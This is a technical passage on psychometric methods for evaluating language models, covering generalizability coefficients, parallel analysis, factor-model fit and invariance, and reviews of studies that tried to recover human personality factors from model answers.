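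Repeated answers can also be identical because of caching. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used language models to judge other models' answers and asked for each judgment three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were copies of earlier responses, cached by the service between him and the models. The σ²(e) estimated from these repeats would have been zero. He noticed because he had logged each response's identifier, and anyone building rows by repeated sampling should do the same.

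### What to measure when there is only one model

The accuracy formula gives a standard error but no coefficient, because a coefficient requires variance between the objects measured, and a study of one model has no variance between models. Brennan (2022), in *Confounded Effects*, explains that when a facet has only one condition, at least two effects cannot be separated. With one model, that model's peculiarities cannot be separated from what all models have in common.

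Kriegmair and Wulff's word-rating study shows how large the merged part can be. Each of the ten models rated every word five times on each scale that included it, which gave 74.9 million ratings. The model was

rating = average + word + model + (model × word) + residual

Word differences shared by all the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9%. A researcher with only one of the ten models would find these combined in one word component of about 49%, and could not tell how much of it was specific to that model.

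The object therefore has to be something that varies within the model, and the coefficient depends on which object the researcher chooses:

- **Items.** In the accuracy example, the question is whether the same items would turn out hard for this model in new wordings and samples. With one wording and ten samples, the coefficient is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03 + 0.008) = 0.72. With ten wordings and one sample, it is 0.90.
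- **Personas.** The question is whether the characters would keep their order on new items and wordings.
- **A profile.** The question is whether the pattern of one respondent's scores across several traits or topics would recur under new conditions.

*Measure what Matters* (2025) has data for comparing two of these objects. Models played personas and chose what to do in described situations. The situation accounted for about 39% of the variance in responses and the persona for about 3.7%. If every persona answers the same situations, and the remaining 57.3% is all error, then ten situations give a coefficient for personas of 3.7/(3.7 + 5.73) = 0.39. With situations as the object and ten personas as the facet, the coefficient is 39/(39 + 5.73) = 0.87. Reaching 0.80 for personas would take about 62 situations. The true number is probably lower, since the remaining variance may include consistent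 differences in how personas react to particular situations.

A coefficient can be low even when the measurements agree, if the subjects differ little from one another. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the ratings of models on one dimension had a coefficient of 0.60, the lowest in the study. The raters agreed well enough, but almost every model scored near the top, so there was little variance between models. The same would happen in a persona study whose characters had similar traits.

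### Preferences that depend on the instrument

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to preference profiles. Earlier studies had asked models about things like shutdown or repetitive work and reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in models, topics and methods at once. Hung tested eight models on the same 15 outcomes using five instruments, with five repeats of each combination.

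In two instruments, the model either chose between two outcomes or predicted its own next choice. Two others offered points at a rising cost, described in numbers or in words, and recorded where the model stopped. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes. Because the five scores have different units, Hung standardised them within each pairing of model and instrument. This forces the variance components for models, instruments and their interaction to zero, leaving only the pattern across outcomes.

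| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

A model's individual preferences split into a part that stays the same across instruments (second row) and a part that changes (fourth row). The changing part is 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6% of the two combined. When Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument had no effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and never more than 44.2%.

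The coefficient for a model's profile is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.051. Unlimited repeats with the five instruments would raise it only to 0.42, because repeats don't shrink the instrument term. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

The average hides large differences between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, so the five models' relative positions on that outcome were fairly stable. It was zero for deletion of weights, loss of memory between conversations, a cut in computing resources and leaving a distressing interaction.

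Hung's single-author paper came out of a research sprint in August 2026, and its estimates depend on few models. The method needed a complete table, so Hung dropped Claude, Llama and Hermes, which had given too many unusable answers. The five instruments are also not independent. The two choice instruments agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.99) and the two cost scales agreed closely (r = 0.86), while choices and cost scales correlated at 0.01 and −0.29. Hung concedes that a wording error in one scale could explain the negative value. The figure of 38 is a rough extrapolation because it assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as these five do.

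The same components show what happens with a single model. Its own preferences then merge with those that all the models share, so the object's variance is 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. The instrument terms merge too, and the coefficient for the ordering of the 15 outcomes becomes

0.2162 / (0.2162 + 0.5087/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

This looks much better than 0.348, but most of the gain comes from preferences that the five models have in common.

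Hung's result also raises the question of how much of Kriegmair and Wulff's 16.9% depends on the wording of the prompt. Their study shows that the differences are not due to chance. In data simulated without any interaction, the estimate stayed below 0.033%, and a model's own deviations on the other 13 scales predicted its deviations on one scale better than other models' deviations did. But the five repeats used the same instructions, so the 16.9% includes any part that would change with the wording. Only a design like Hung's can show whether the differences persist under a new prompt.

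### The ceiling set by a single wording or judge

Anand studied benchmarks in which a language model gives each answer a score, with the tested systems as the object. He had nine judges score 42 systems on items from three public benchmarks, three times each, from 0 to 5. (A fourth set of items that he selected himself had a slightly different group of systems.) With one judge, adding items removes every error term except the interaction between systems and judges, so the coefficient can't exceed

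σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj))

where s stands for systems and j for judges. For MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, this limit was 0.60, so no number of items could bring a single judge to the conventional 0.80. Two changes to the procedure raised it. With MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers, the limit went from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, in a smaller test that covered both orders, it was 0.99.

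The same limit applies when each persona in a within-model population has only one prompt wording. Suppose the variance is 0.15 for personas and 0.05 for the interaction of personas with wordings. The coefficient for new wordings then can't exceed 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, however many items the questionnaire has. Alpha doesn't show this limit because, with one wording, it counts both components as differences between personas. If the remaining variance is 0.70 per item, a 50-item questionnaire has an alpha of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.014) = 0.93, but its coefficient for new wordings is 0.15/(0.20 + 0.014) = 0.70.

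### Few conditions and negative estimates

Variance components are hard to estimate from a few conditions. With five wordings, the 95% interval for σ²(v) runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, even if the wordings are a random sample with normally distributed effects and other noise is negligible. In the accuracy example, the standard error with one wording could therefore be from 0.05 to 0.13.

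The most visible case is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. A scaffold is the software around a model that, for example, splits a task among several copies of it. The study then estimated how well the models' ranking on overall safety would hold if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed. One model lacked data for one benchmark, so the calculation used five models. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Dropping one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before the exclusions lowered it to 0.00. The estimate was this unstable despite thousands of answers per model because the variance between models was still estimated from five models.

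Variance estimates can also be negative, although a true variance can't be. The estimate for personas is the variance of their averages minus the amount expected from other sources, so if personas don't differ at all, it falls below zero about half the time. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does for automated essay scores. The zeros for Hung's four outcomes arose this way. They mean that the design could not separate differences between models from noise on those outcomes, not that the models respond identically. Researchers should also report the original values, since a large negative value suggests that the statistical model is wrong.

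### Wordings are not a random sample

Generalizability theory treats the conditions as random draws from a universe, but nobody has a list of all acceptable prompts to draw from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three kinds of prompt, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as samples from the strategies that people commonly use. This is an assumption that can't be tested with three prompts.

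The choice of universe can decide the result. Messing wrote a fifth wording for MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the answer. He excluded it because he requires variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Had he kept it and counted the cut-off responses as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but the 2.7% applies only to his narrowly defined universe. Schwager and colleagues attributed a far larger share of variance to wording and format, probably in part because they also varied the answer symbols.

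Anand's limit for MT-Bench likewise rose from 0.60 to 0.80 when he included only the six current-generation judges. Researchers therefore need to describe the universe when they report a coefficient. For a within-model population, that means publishing every wording, how they wrote the wordings and which ones they rejected.

The G study's design also affects what the components mean. In *Brittlebench* (2026), each item has its own set of rewordings, so the analysis can't separate σ²(v) from σ²(iv). Its main results also include run-to-run noise in the share for prompts, so the paper calls that share an upper bound. Giving every item the same set of instructions makes it possible to separate the two components, and running each prompt more than once makes it possible to separate the noise from the prompt share.

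### Variance components and factors

Like alpha, the generalizability coefficient does not show how many factors underlie the items. When personas answer a set of items under one wording, the variance component for personas equals the average covariance between items, so three unrelated traits and a single weak factor can give identical components.

A multivariate version of the theory gives each object several universe scores and estimates the covariances between them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies it to essays by 30 students, rated by two humans and seven AI raters, with story writing and email replies as the two scores. In a persona study, the scores could be the five trait scales. The estimated covariances would be free of the noise from wordings and samples, which would make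 them a better starting point for a factor analysis of the scales. But the researcher has to assign the items to scales beforehand, so the method can't show whether they belong together.

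## Running the factor analysis and its null tests

After screening the answers and estimating the variance components, the researcher next has to determine how many factors the items share. Software will return loadings for almost any table, even one of random numbers, so most steps of the analysis need a comparison with data that contain no factors.

### Preparing the correlations

The researcher first drops items that got the same answer on every sheet and reports which ones were dropped. GPT-4 Turbo, which Peereboom and colleagues excluded, answered "not at all like me" to every item about sadistic cruelty on all 401 sheets, so that subscale had no variance. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, as cited by Suchecki and Florès, found almost no variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several nuanced questions and called this a "correct answer" effect. If most of the dropped items are reverse-keyed,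 the remaining scale is unbalanced and the researcher has to re-estimate the response bias.

The next choice is the type of correlation. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation treats the answers 1 to 5 as evenly spaced measurements. The polychoric correlation assumes that a continuous, normally distributed tendency underlies each item and that four cut-off points divide it into the five answers. It estimates the correlation between these tendencies. The two correlations differ most when items have few categories or lopsided answers. If the answers to two yes/no items each split evenly and the underlying tendencies correlate at 0.5, the Pearson correlation is only 0.33.

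Polychoric correlations suit five-point answers, but they become unreliable when a model rarely uses some categories, because a few rows then determine the estimate. Researchers can merge the rare categories and report Pearson results alongside the polychoric ones. If answer probabilities are available, researchers can instead compute Pearson correlations on each item's expected answer, which is continuous. For seven models, Contreras found that these expected answers correlated at r = 0.999 with the averages of 30 sampled answers.

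Two checks then show whether the matrix is worth factoring. Bartlett's test assesses whether all the correlations could be zero. The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) index compares the correlations with the partial correlations, which are the correlations left between two items after controlling for all the others. If a few factors drive many items, the partial correlations are small and the index is close to 1. The usual minimum is 0.6. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire about dark personality traits passed Bartlett's test but failed the KMO check, so Peereboom and colleagues did not factor them. Some items covaried, but not in the pattern a few shared factors would produce.

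### Factors in pure noise

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix are the variances of its principal components, and for 60 items they add up to 60. If the items were unrelated and the table had infinitely many rows, every eigenvalue would be 1. Kaiser's rule therefore keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1.

With a finite table, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues out. For n rows and p unrelated items, the largest is close to

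(1 + √(p/n))²

In a table of 400 rows and 60 independent items, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is about (1 + √0.15)² = 1.92. About 27 of the 60 eigenvalues will exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule would keep about 27 factors even though the table has none. Peereboom and colleagues used this rule together with a scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues in descending order on which the analyst looks for a bend.

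Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with one from simulated noise. Horn used random numbers, but a later version, which *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes, shuffles the real data:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Shuffle each item's answers across the rows, separately for every item. Each item keeps its own distribution of answers but loses its connection to the others.
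3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table with the same type of correlation, and repeat the shuffling several hundred times.
4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled first eigenvalues. Then compare the second with the second, and stop at the first failure.

Horn compared the eigenvalues with the average of the simulated ones, and the R tutorial in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) does the same. The 95th percentile is a safer threshold, because the first eigenvalue of a table without any factors will exceed the average about half the time. In Krakauer's data on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which Kaiser's rule would have kept. The 95th percentile from 10,000 shuffles was 1.92, so the analysis kept only one factor.

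Parallel analysis can still give the wrong number of factors. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites a review that found parallel analysis the most accurate method and reported that its errors are mostly extra factors. Parallel analysis can also miss factors through shadowing, when one very strong factor hides weaker ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses a version designed to prevent this. If the first of 60 eigenvalues is 25, the other 59 average only 0.59, so a second eigenvalue of 1.5 stands out. But shuffling spreads the first factor's variance over the noise, which raises the threshold for the second eigenvalue to about 1.8, and the test misses the second factor. Removing each accepted factor from the data before testing the next one fixes this. Shadowing matters for language models because their answers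 often contain one dominant factor.

A factor that passes the shuffled null test reflects real covariance, but that covariance may come from response bias, temperature or question order instead of a trait. Repeated samples in fresh contexts have no covariance between items, so parallel analysis should almost always find no factors in them, which makes them a good test of the software.

### Ten samples from each of fifty personas

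The formulas above assume independent rows. A researcher who draws ten answer sheets from each of 50 personas has 500 rows but only 50 clusters, since the ten sheets of one persona resemble each other. If a share ρ of each item's variance lies between personas and each persona supplies m sheets, then for two unrelated items the chance correlation varies as much as it would with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

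independent rows. If ρ is 0.8, the 500 rows are worth 500/6.76, or about 74.

The 60 items in this table have no factors, yet their largest eigenvalue is about 3.8. A null that shuffles single rows gives a largest eigenvalue of only 1.81. About a dozen of the table's eigenvalues exceed that, so the analyst would accept that many meaningless factors.

One solution is to average each persona's ten answer sheets and analyse the resulting 50 rows, for which the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is about 4.4. Another is to keep all 500 rows but shuffle each item's answers by persona, so that a persona's ten answers to the item move together to another persona. If the personas also share a set of prompt wordings, the researcher should first subtract each wording's average from its rows.

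Confidence intervals need the same unit, so for a persona population each bootstrap draw should take a persona with all of its sheets. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared language models with 263 Lithuanian employees and drew whole respondents with replacement 200 times. The duplicated rows lowered every similarity score, so they used the draws only for standard errors and took the estimates from the original data.

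### Rotation, fit and improper solutions

After choosing the number of factors, the analyst rotates them. Many sets of loadings with that number of factors reproduce the correlations equally well, and rotation selects one in which most items each load strongly on only one factor. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique methods such as oblimin let them correlate. Oblique rotation is the better default for personas, because the designer or the model may have linked the traits.

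The basic measure of misfit in a confirmatory analysis is χ², which grows with the gap between the observed and implied covariances and with the number of rows. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. Researchers usually report three indices:

- CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ²₀ − df₀), where the subscript 0 marks a baseline model with no correlations between items. Values of 0.95 or more count as good.
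- RMSEA = √((χ² − df)/(df(n − 1))), with 0.06 or less as good.
- SRMR, the typical difference between observed and implied correlations, with 0.08 or less as good.

Clustered rows distort these indices too. In the persona example, the correct model has no factors, but the software treats the 500 rows as independent, which makes χ² about 6.8 times too large. The RMSEA is then √(5.76/499) = 0.11, which indicates a poor fit even though the model is correct.

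The thresholds are strict even for human data. The questionnaire's published six-factor structure had a CFI of only 0.75 when fitted to responses from Peereboom and colleagues' human volunteers, so a model's CFI needs to be compared with a human value. CFI also tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows. CFI was 0.53 for Contreras's 100 items and 0.81 when he kept only the six best items for each factor.

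Sometimes the estimation gives no result, or gives an improper solution, which contains impossible values. Suppose the items within each of two scales correlate at 0.36, but items from different scales correlate at 0.40. The estimated correlation between the two factors is then 0.40/0.36 = 1.11, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Response bias can cause this in model data, because forward-keyed items from two different scales may correlate more strongly than forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items from the same scale.

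| Result | Likely causes in model data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor correlation above 1 | The rows do not separate the two traits, or response bias links the scales | Forward and reverse means; a model with the two factors merged |
| Negative leftover variance | Two nearly identical items, or a factor with only two items | Item pairs that correlate above 0.9 |
| Correlation matrix not positive definite (an eigenvalue at or below zero) | Duplicate columns, more items than independent rows, or polychoric correlations estimated pair by pair | Number of distinct rows; smallest eigenvalue |
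| No convergence | Hardly any covariance to explain, or rarely used answer categories | Shuffled null; count of each answer |

Peereboom and colleagues ran into the first of these problems with GPT-3.5 and the last with GPT-4. Averaging can cause the third, because a correlation matrix of 60 items computed from 50 averaged rows has at most 49 positive eigenvalues. Some software repairs such a matrix automatically, and the analyst should report any such repair.

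### Comparing the loadings with human ones

A factor analysis can produce the expected number of factors without grouping the items as expected. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five language models a questionnaire on self-regulated learning with five theoretical factors. Parallel analysis produced between four and seven factors, depending on the model. It produced five for Claude, but one of them combined the items of three scales.

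Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings themselves. For the loadings λ of the items on a factor in one group and κ in the other,

φ = Σλᵢκᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σκᵢ²)

By convention, a congruence coefficient (φ) of 0.85 to 0.94 means that two factors are fairly similar, and 0.95 or higher counts as equivalence. φ ignores the overall size of the loadings, and it can be high even when their patterns differ. If four items load at 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 in people and at 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 in a model, φ is 0.90, although the strongest items in one group are the weakest in the other.

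Congruence therefore needs its own null test. *Plausible but Not Valid* shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times, each time rematching the factors to the human ones and recalculating φ. The average φ after shuffling was between 0.71 and 0.76 on three of the four questionnaires and 0.37 on the fourth. On a questionnaire about work engagement, 37 models had an average φ of 0.86, just above the conventional threshold, but 10 of them were not significantly better than chance at the 5% level.

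It is useful to have a ceiling as well as a floor, meaning the score that one human sample gets when compared with another. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best language models on an overall index of similarity to the human data, so the index could not rank models against people at that sample size. For congruence, the researcher can estimate the ceiling by splitting the human sample in half at random and calculating φ between the halves.

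### Measurement invariance

Identical factor loadings are not enough to make a model's score comparable with a person's. The test must also have measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, says that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if it exists there at all.

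The test fits one confirmatory model to both groups and adds restrictions step by step. It uses each item's intercept, the average answer of respondents whose factor score is zero. The last column shows results from *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which compared simulated men and women.

| Step | What must be equal in both groups | What this allows | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
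| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Testing the next step | 0.954 |
| Metric | Loadings | Comparing how the trait relates to other variables | 0.953 |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Comparing average trait levels | 0.932 |
| Residual | Leftover variances as well | Attributing all group differences in the items to the factors | 0.931 |

A common rule rejects a step if CFI falls by more than 0.01. By that rule, the simulated men and women had equal loadings but unequal intercepts, so their average scores are not comparable. A model that answers half a point closer to "agree" than people do would produce the same pattern in a comparison with human data.

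The first step requires the structure to fit reasonably well in each group separately. Peereboom and colleagues could not begin because it did not fit well enough, and *Plausible but Not Valid* dropped a similar check because its confirmatory models did not converge reliably. The persona group also needs one row per persona, or the software will overstate the precision of that group's estimates.

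### Replicating on new prompts

A replication is more informative when its two datasets differ more. Contreras's five factors had a congruence of at least 0.957 between two halves of his data, but both halves contained the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that the models' answers are repeatable. In a harder test that left out one developer's models at a time, the lowest congruence for any factor fell to 0.81 without Anthropic's models and 0.84 without Google's.

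For a persona population, the first test should find the factors in some of the personas and check whether the same structure appears in the others. Splitting each persona's ten sheets into two sets of five would make almost any structure replicate, because both sets would come from the same personas. A second test should use instructions and item wordings that were not in the first analysis.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) replicated factors across three within-model populations. They built each population from one starting model, using system prompts, examples or further training to strengthen or weaken traits such as narcissism. Another language model scored every altered version on 19 traits, which gave 73 to 89 rows per population. Three factors appeared in all three populations with a congruence of at least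 0.92, while the 95th percentile for random data was 0.58. Two of the starting models were versions of the same Qwen model, and all three populations used the same kinds of demonstrations. Hunter and colleagues say that they cannot cleanly separate the properties of the models from those of the demonstrations. Repeating the analysis with newly written demonstrations would test whether the factors depend on the originals.

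### What a published analysis should report

- What a row stands for, and the number of personas, wordings or models behind the rows.
- The constant items that the researchers dropped, listed by scale, and how often the model used each answer.
- The type of correlation, and whether the software had to repair the matrix.
- The real eigenvalues beside the shuffled ones, and whether the shuffling moved single rows or whole clusters.
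- The fit indices for the model and for people on the same items, including any improper solution.
- The full table of loadings, with the congruence expected by chance and between two human samples.
- The result on personas and wordings that the researchers kept out of the first analysis.

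## Attempts to recover human personality factors in one model

In four studies from 2023 and 2024, researchers looked for the factors of human personality in the answers of single language models. They all used questionnaires whose structure psychologists had already established with people, but they built the rows of their datasets in different ways. Their conclusions range from "reliable and valid" to doubt that language models have such traits at all. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and have been superseded, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same designs.

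### Scale scores from 1,250 profiles

The most favourable result comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Each row combined one of 50 short biographies with one of five phrases introducing the item and one of five ways of listing the answer options, giving 1,250 rows per model. For each row, the model answered 419 items: 300 from one Big Five questionnaire, 44 from another, and 75 on related matters such as aggression, mood and creativity. The researchers gave each item a fresh context and recorded the most probable answer option instead of drawing one at random, so all the covariance between items came from the biographies and the two kinds of wording.

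The researchers tested 18 models and accepted a model's scores as valid only if they passed three kinds of test, all calculated on scale scores:

- Reliability: Cronbach's alpha and two similar indices had to be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between questionnaires: a trait's score on the long questionnaire had to correlate at 0.60 or more with the same trait on the short one. This correlation also had to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average.
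- Links to other tests: scores had to relate to the other tests as they do in people, so that agreeableness, for example, went with low aggression.

The table shows the second test. The last column is the average absolute correlation between different traits, calculated by subtracting the difference from the first correlation.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Difference from other traits | Different traits |
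|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 | not meaningful |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

In the base models, the two questionnaires gave unrelated scores for the same trait. The tuned models did much better, and the larger ones usually did best. In Flan-PaLM 540B, a tuned Google model, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity.

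The last column is less encouraging because scores for different traits correlated at about 0.4 even in the best models, whereas the Big Five are only weakly related in people. Some of this correlation may come from the wording, since an instruction that pushes the model towards high numbers will do so on both questionnaires.

Response bias may also explain why two reliability indices disagreed for the base version of PaLM 62B. Its alphas ran from −0.55 to 0.67, but its omega, which measures how much of the variance comes from common factors, was above 0.99 for every trait. If bias makes forward and reverse items rise together, they cancel out in alpha after the researcher reverse-scores the reverse items. A program that reverses items according to their loadings would still find one very strong factor. This explanation is untested, but it shows why one reliability index is not enough.

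### Item structure in the same data

The researchers gave three reasons for not relying on conventional factor analysis. They were not constructing a new test. Their data reused the same biographies across rows, so it lacked the random individual variation that factor analysis needs. Finally, they argued that scale scores need no check of the factor structure as long as they pass the other tests.

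The argument about biographies is sound, and it also means that the correlations between scales rest on about 50 characters, not 1,250 respondents. The argument about scale scores is doubtful, and their own exploratory analysis of the 300 items counts against it. They extracted five factors from each of the 13 models whose items covaried enough, named each factor after the trait with the largest loadings on it, and calculated the share of items that loaded at 0.30 or more on their own trait's factor. That share was over 72% for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o but under 45% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, even though Mixtral had passed most of the tests on scale scores with good or excellent results.

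A factor could also differ a lot from the scale of the same name. The extraversion factor correlated with the extraversion scale at 0.41 in GPT-4o and at only 0.19 in Llama 2-Chat 70B, where the two shared about 4% of their variance. The average correlation across the five traits was higher, from 0.62 to 0.73 in the four models reported, and the researchers took this as support for the scales. But the analysis always extracted five factors, so it could not have shown that a model's answers had two or nine. It also had no human sample or set of shuffled items for judging whether a share of 72% is high.

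### A hundred personas and no clean blocks

Sühr and colleagues took personas from the same source and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and collected 100 answer sheets per model in each of three settings:

- a persona, with every item in a fresh context;
- a persona, with all earlier items and answers in the context;
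- no persona, with the first answer fixed by the researchers and the rest in a shared context.

They also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a persona or a fixed answer, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Most items had no variance, so there was nothing to analyse.

For the other settings, they extracted five components and rotated them. In human data, the loadings form a clean block for each trait, but no model produced these blocks in any setting. GPT-4 came closest, with a few partial blocks. Llama 2 had two components instead of five when the first answer was fixed.

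Part of their explanation is agreement bias, which keeps forward and reverse items from loading in opposite directions. They suggest that this bias may come from RLHF, because human raters may prefer models that agree with them. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because some models in Meyer's later data leaned towards low answers.

The sample size is a weakness. With 100 rows, even 60 unrelated items would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3.1, so some untidiness is inevitable. The human loadings came from much larger samples, and the researchers did not check how clean the blocks look in a random sample of 100 people. However, noise of this kind wouldn't explain Llama 2's two components.

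### Biographies against demographic profiles

Petrov and colleagues compared two kinds of persona, 150 biographies and 1,000 demographic profiles, in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They kept the instruction and answer format the same because earlier work had found that these made little difference. They let the models write freely and recorded the first digit in each reply. When they counted only replies that began with a digit, an overwhelming proportion were "3", so the rule for reading answers affected the data before any analysis.

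With biographies, GPT-4's answers had acceptable alphas and distributions close to human ones, and the scales related to tests of mood, aggression and creativity in the expected ways. But the Big Five correlated with one another much more strongly than in the comparison sample of 123,828 people. In a confirmatory analysis, most loadings were similar to the human ones except for neuroticism, where all but one were below 0.40.

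The demographic profiles gave worse results. Alphas were low, both models' answers were skewed towards the desirable end of each trait, and the confirmatory analysis of GPT-4's data failed because the covariance matrix had a negative eigenvalue. The simulated trait scores differed from those of the matching real people by an average of 0.62 points for GPT-4 and 0.63 for GPT-3.5. If the real scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9, giving everyone the average score would produce an average error of 0.56 to 0.72, so the simulated scores may have been no more accurate than that.

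The five-factor model seemed to fit responses from GPT-3.5 with demographic profiles as well as it fit people's responses, with an RMSEA of 0.06 for both, even though most of the GPT-3.5 loadings were below 0.50. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox: poor data can fit well because weak loadings imply correlations close to zero. If two items each have a loading of 0.8 on the same factor, the model implies that they correlate at 0.64, and the misfit is large if they turn out to be unrelated. If the loadings are 0.3, the implied correlation is 0.09, so the same error adds almost no misfit.

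GFI, another of their indices, has the opposite problem because it falls in small samples. By a standard approximation, a correct five-factor model of 44 items would score about 0.79 with 150 rows. GPT-4's GFI of 0.52 with biographies is therefore not directly comparable with the human value of 0.81. GPT-4's RMSEA, which allows for sample size, was 0.11, still worse than the human value.

### Repeated samples at random temperatures

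Peereboom and colleagues sampled repeatedly from one prompt at varying temperatures, without personas. They had no usable confirmatory result for any of the three GPT models, so the evidence about item structure comes from their exploratory analyses of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's HEXACO answers.

The human volunteers' answers gave seven factors instead of six, but most items grouped with others from their own trait. GPT-4's answers also gave seven factors and GPT-3.5's gave five, but most of these factors mixed items from different traits. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which is what response bias would produce. GPT-4 also had two small factors that each contained a few related items, one on honesty-humility and one on emotionality.

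To check whether the random temperatures had caused this, the researchers collected another 401 sheets from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. None of these sets gave a sensible structure either. This rules out variation in temperature as the only cause, but it doesn't show that the traits are missing, because a trait that stays constant across repeated samples of one prompt produces no factor.

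The average scores from the same data looked reasonable. All the GPT models scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on sadistic cruelty and on anger at not getting one's due, and Peereboom and colleagues point out that a researcher who saw only these averages might have called the model unsafe.

Correlations between scales were more mixed. In people, honesty-humility correlated at −0.33 to −0.57 with the four dark traits. In GPT-4 the correlations were also negative, at −0.22 to −0.24, which could be taken as evidence of validity. In GPT-3.5 they were positive and almost identical, at 0.40 to 0.41. This similarity suggests that one influence affects all the scales regardless of their content.

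Peereboom and colleagues argue that these correlations should have the human sign even if a model is one individual and not a population. That doesn't follow, because a correlation between people need not hold within one person.

Researchers still compare models by their average scores. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six models and found significant differences on four of the five traits. Extraversion and neuroticism scores also changed with temperature. They suggest that features of a model's architecture may predispose it to a stable trait profile. Scale scores alone can't support that conclusion, because differences in response bias would also make the models' scores differ.

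### How well people's answers fit

People's answers miss the conventional threshold of 0.95 too. The table sets them beside the models' answers, using CFI or the closely related IFI.

| Study and rows | Structure tested | Model's fit | People's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues, GPT-4, 100 personas | One factor for each trait, tested separately | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The same rows | Three subfactors for each trait | 0.55 | 0.90 |
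| The same rows | All five traits together | 0.58 | 0.71, on another questionnaire |
| Petrov and colleagues, GPT-4, 150 biographies | All five traits together | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Petrov and colleagues, GPT-3.5, 1,000 demographic profiles | All five traits together | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Peereboom and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | All six HEXACO traits together | No usable solution | 0.75 |

Petrov's value of 0.75 comes from over 120,000 people, so a small sample can't explain it. A more likely explanation is that the standard factor model lets each item load only on its own trait, while real items often reflect two. Human answers also fall short of 0.95, so missing it is not a failure specific to language models.

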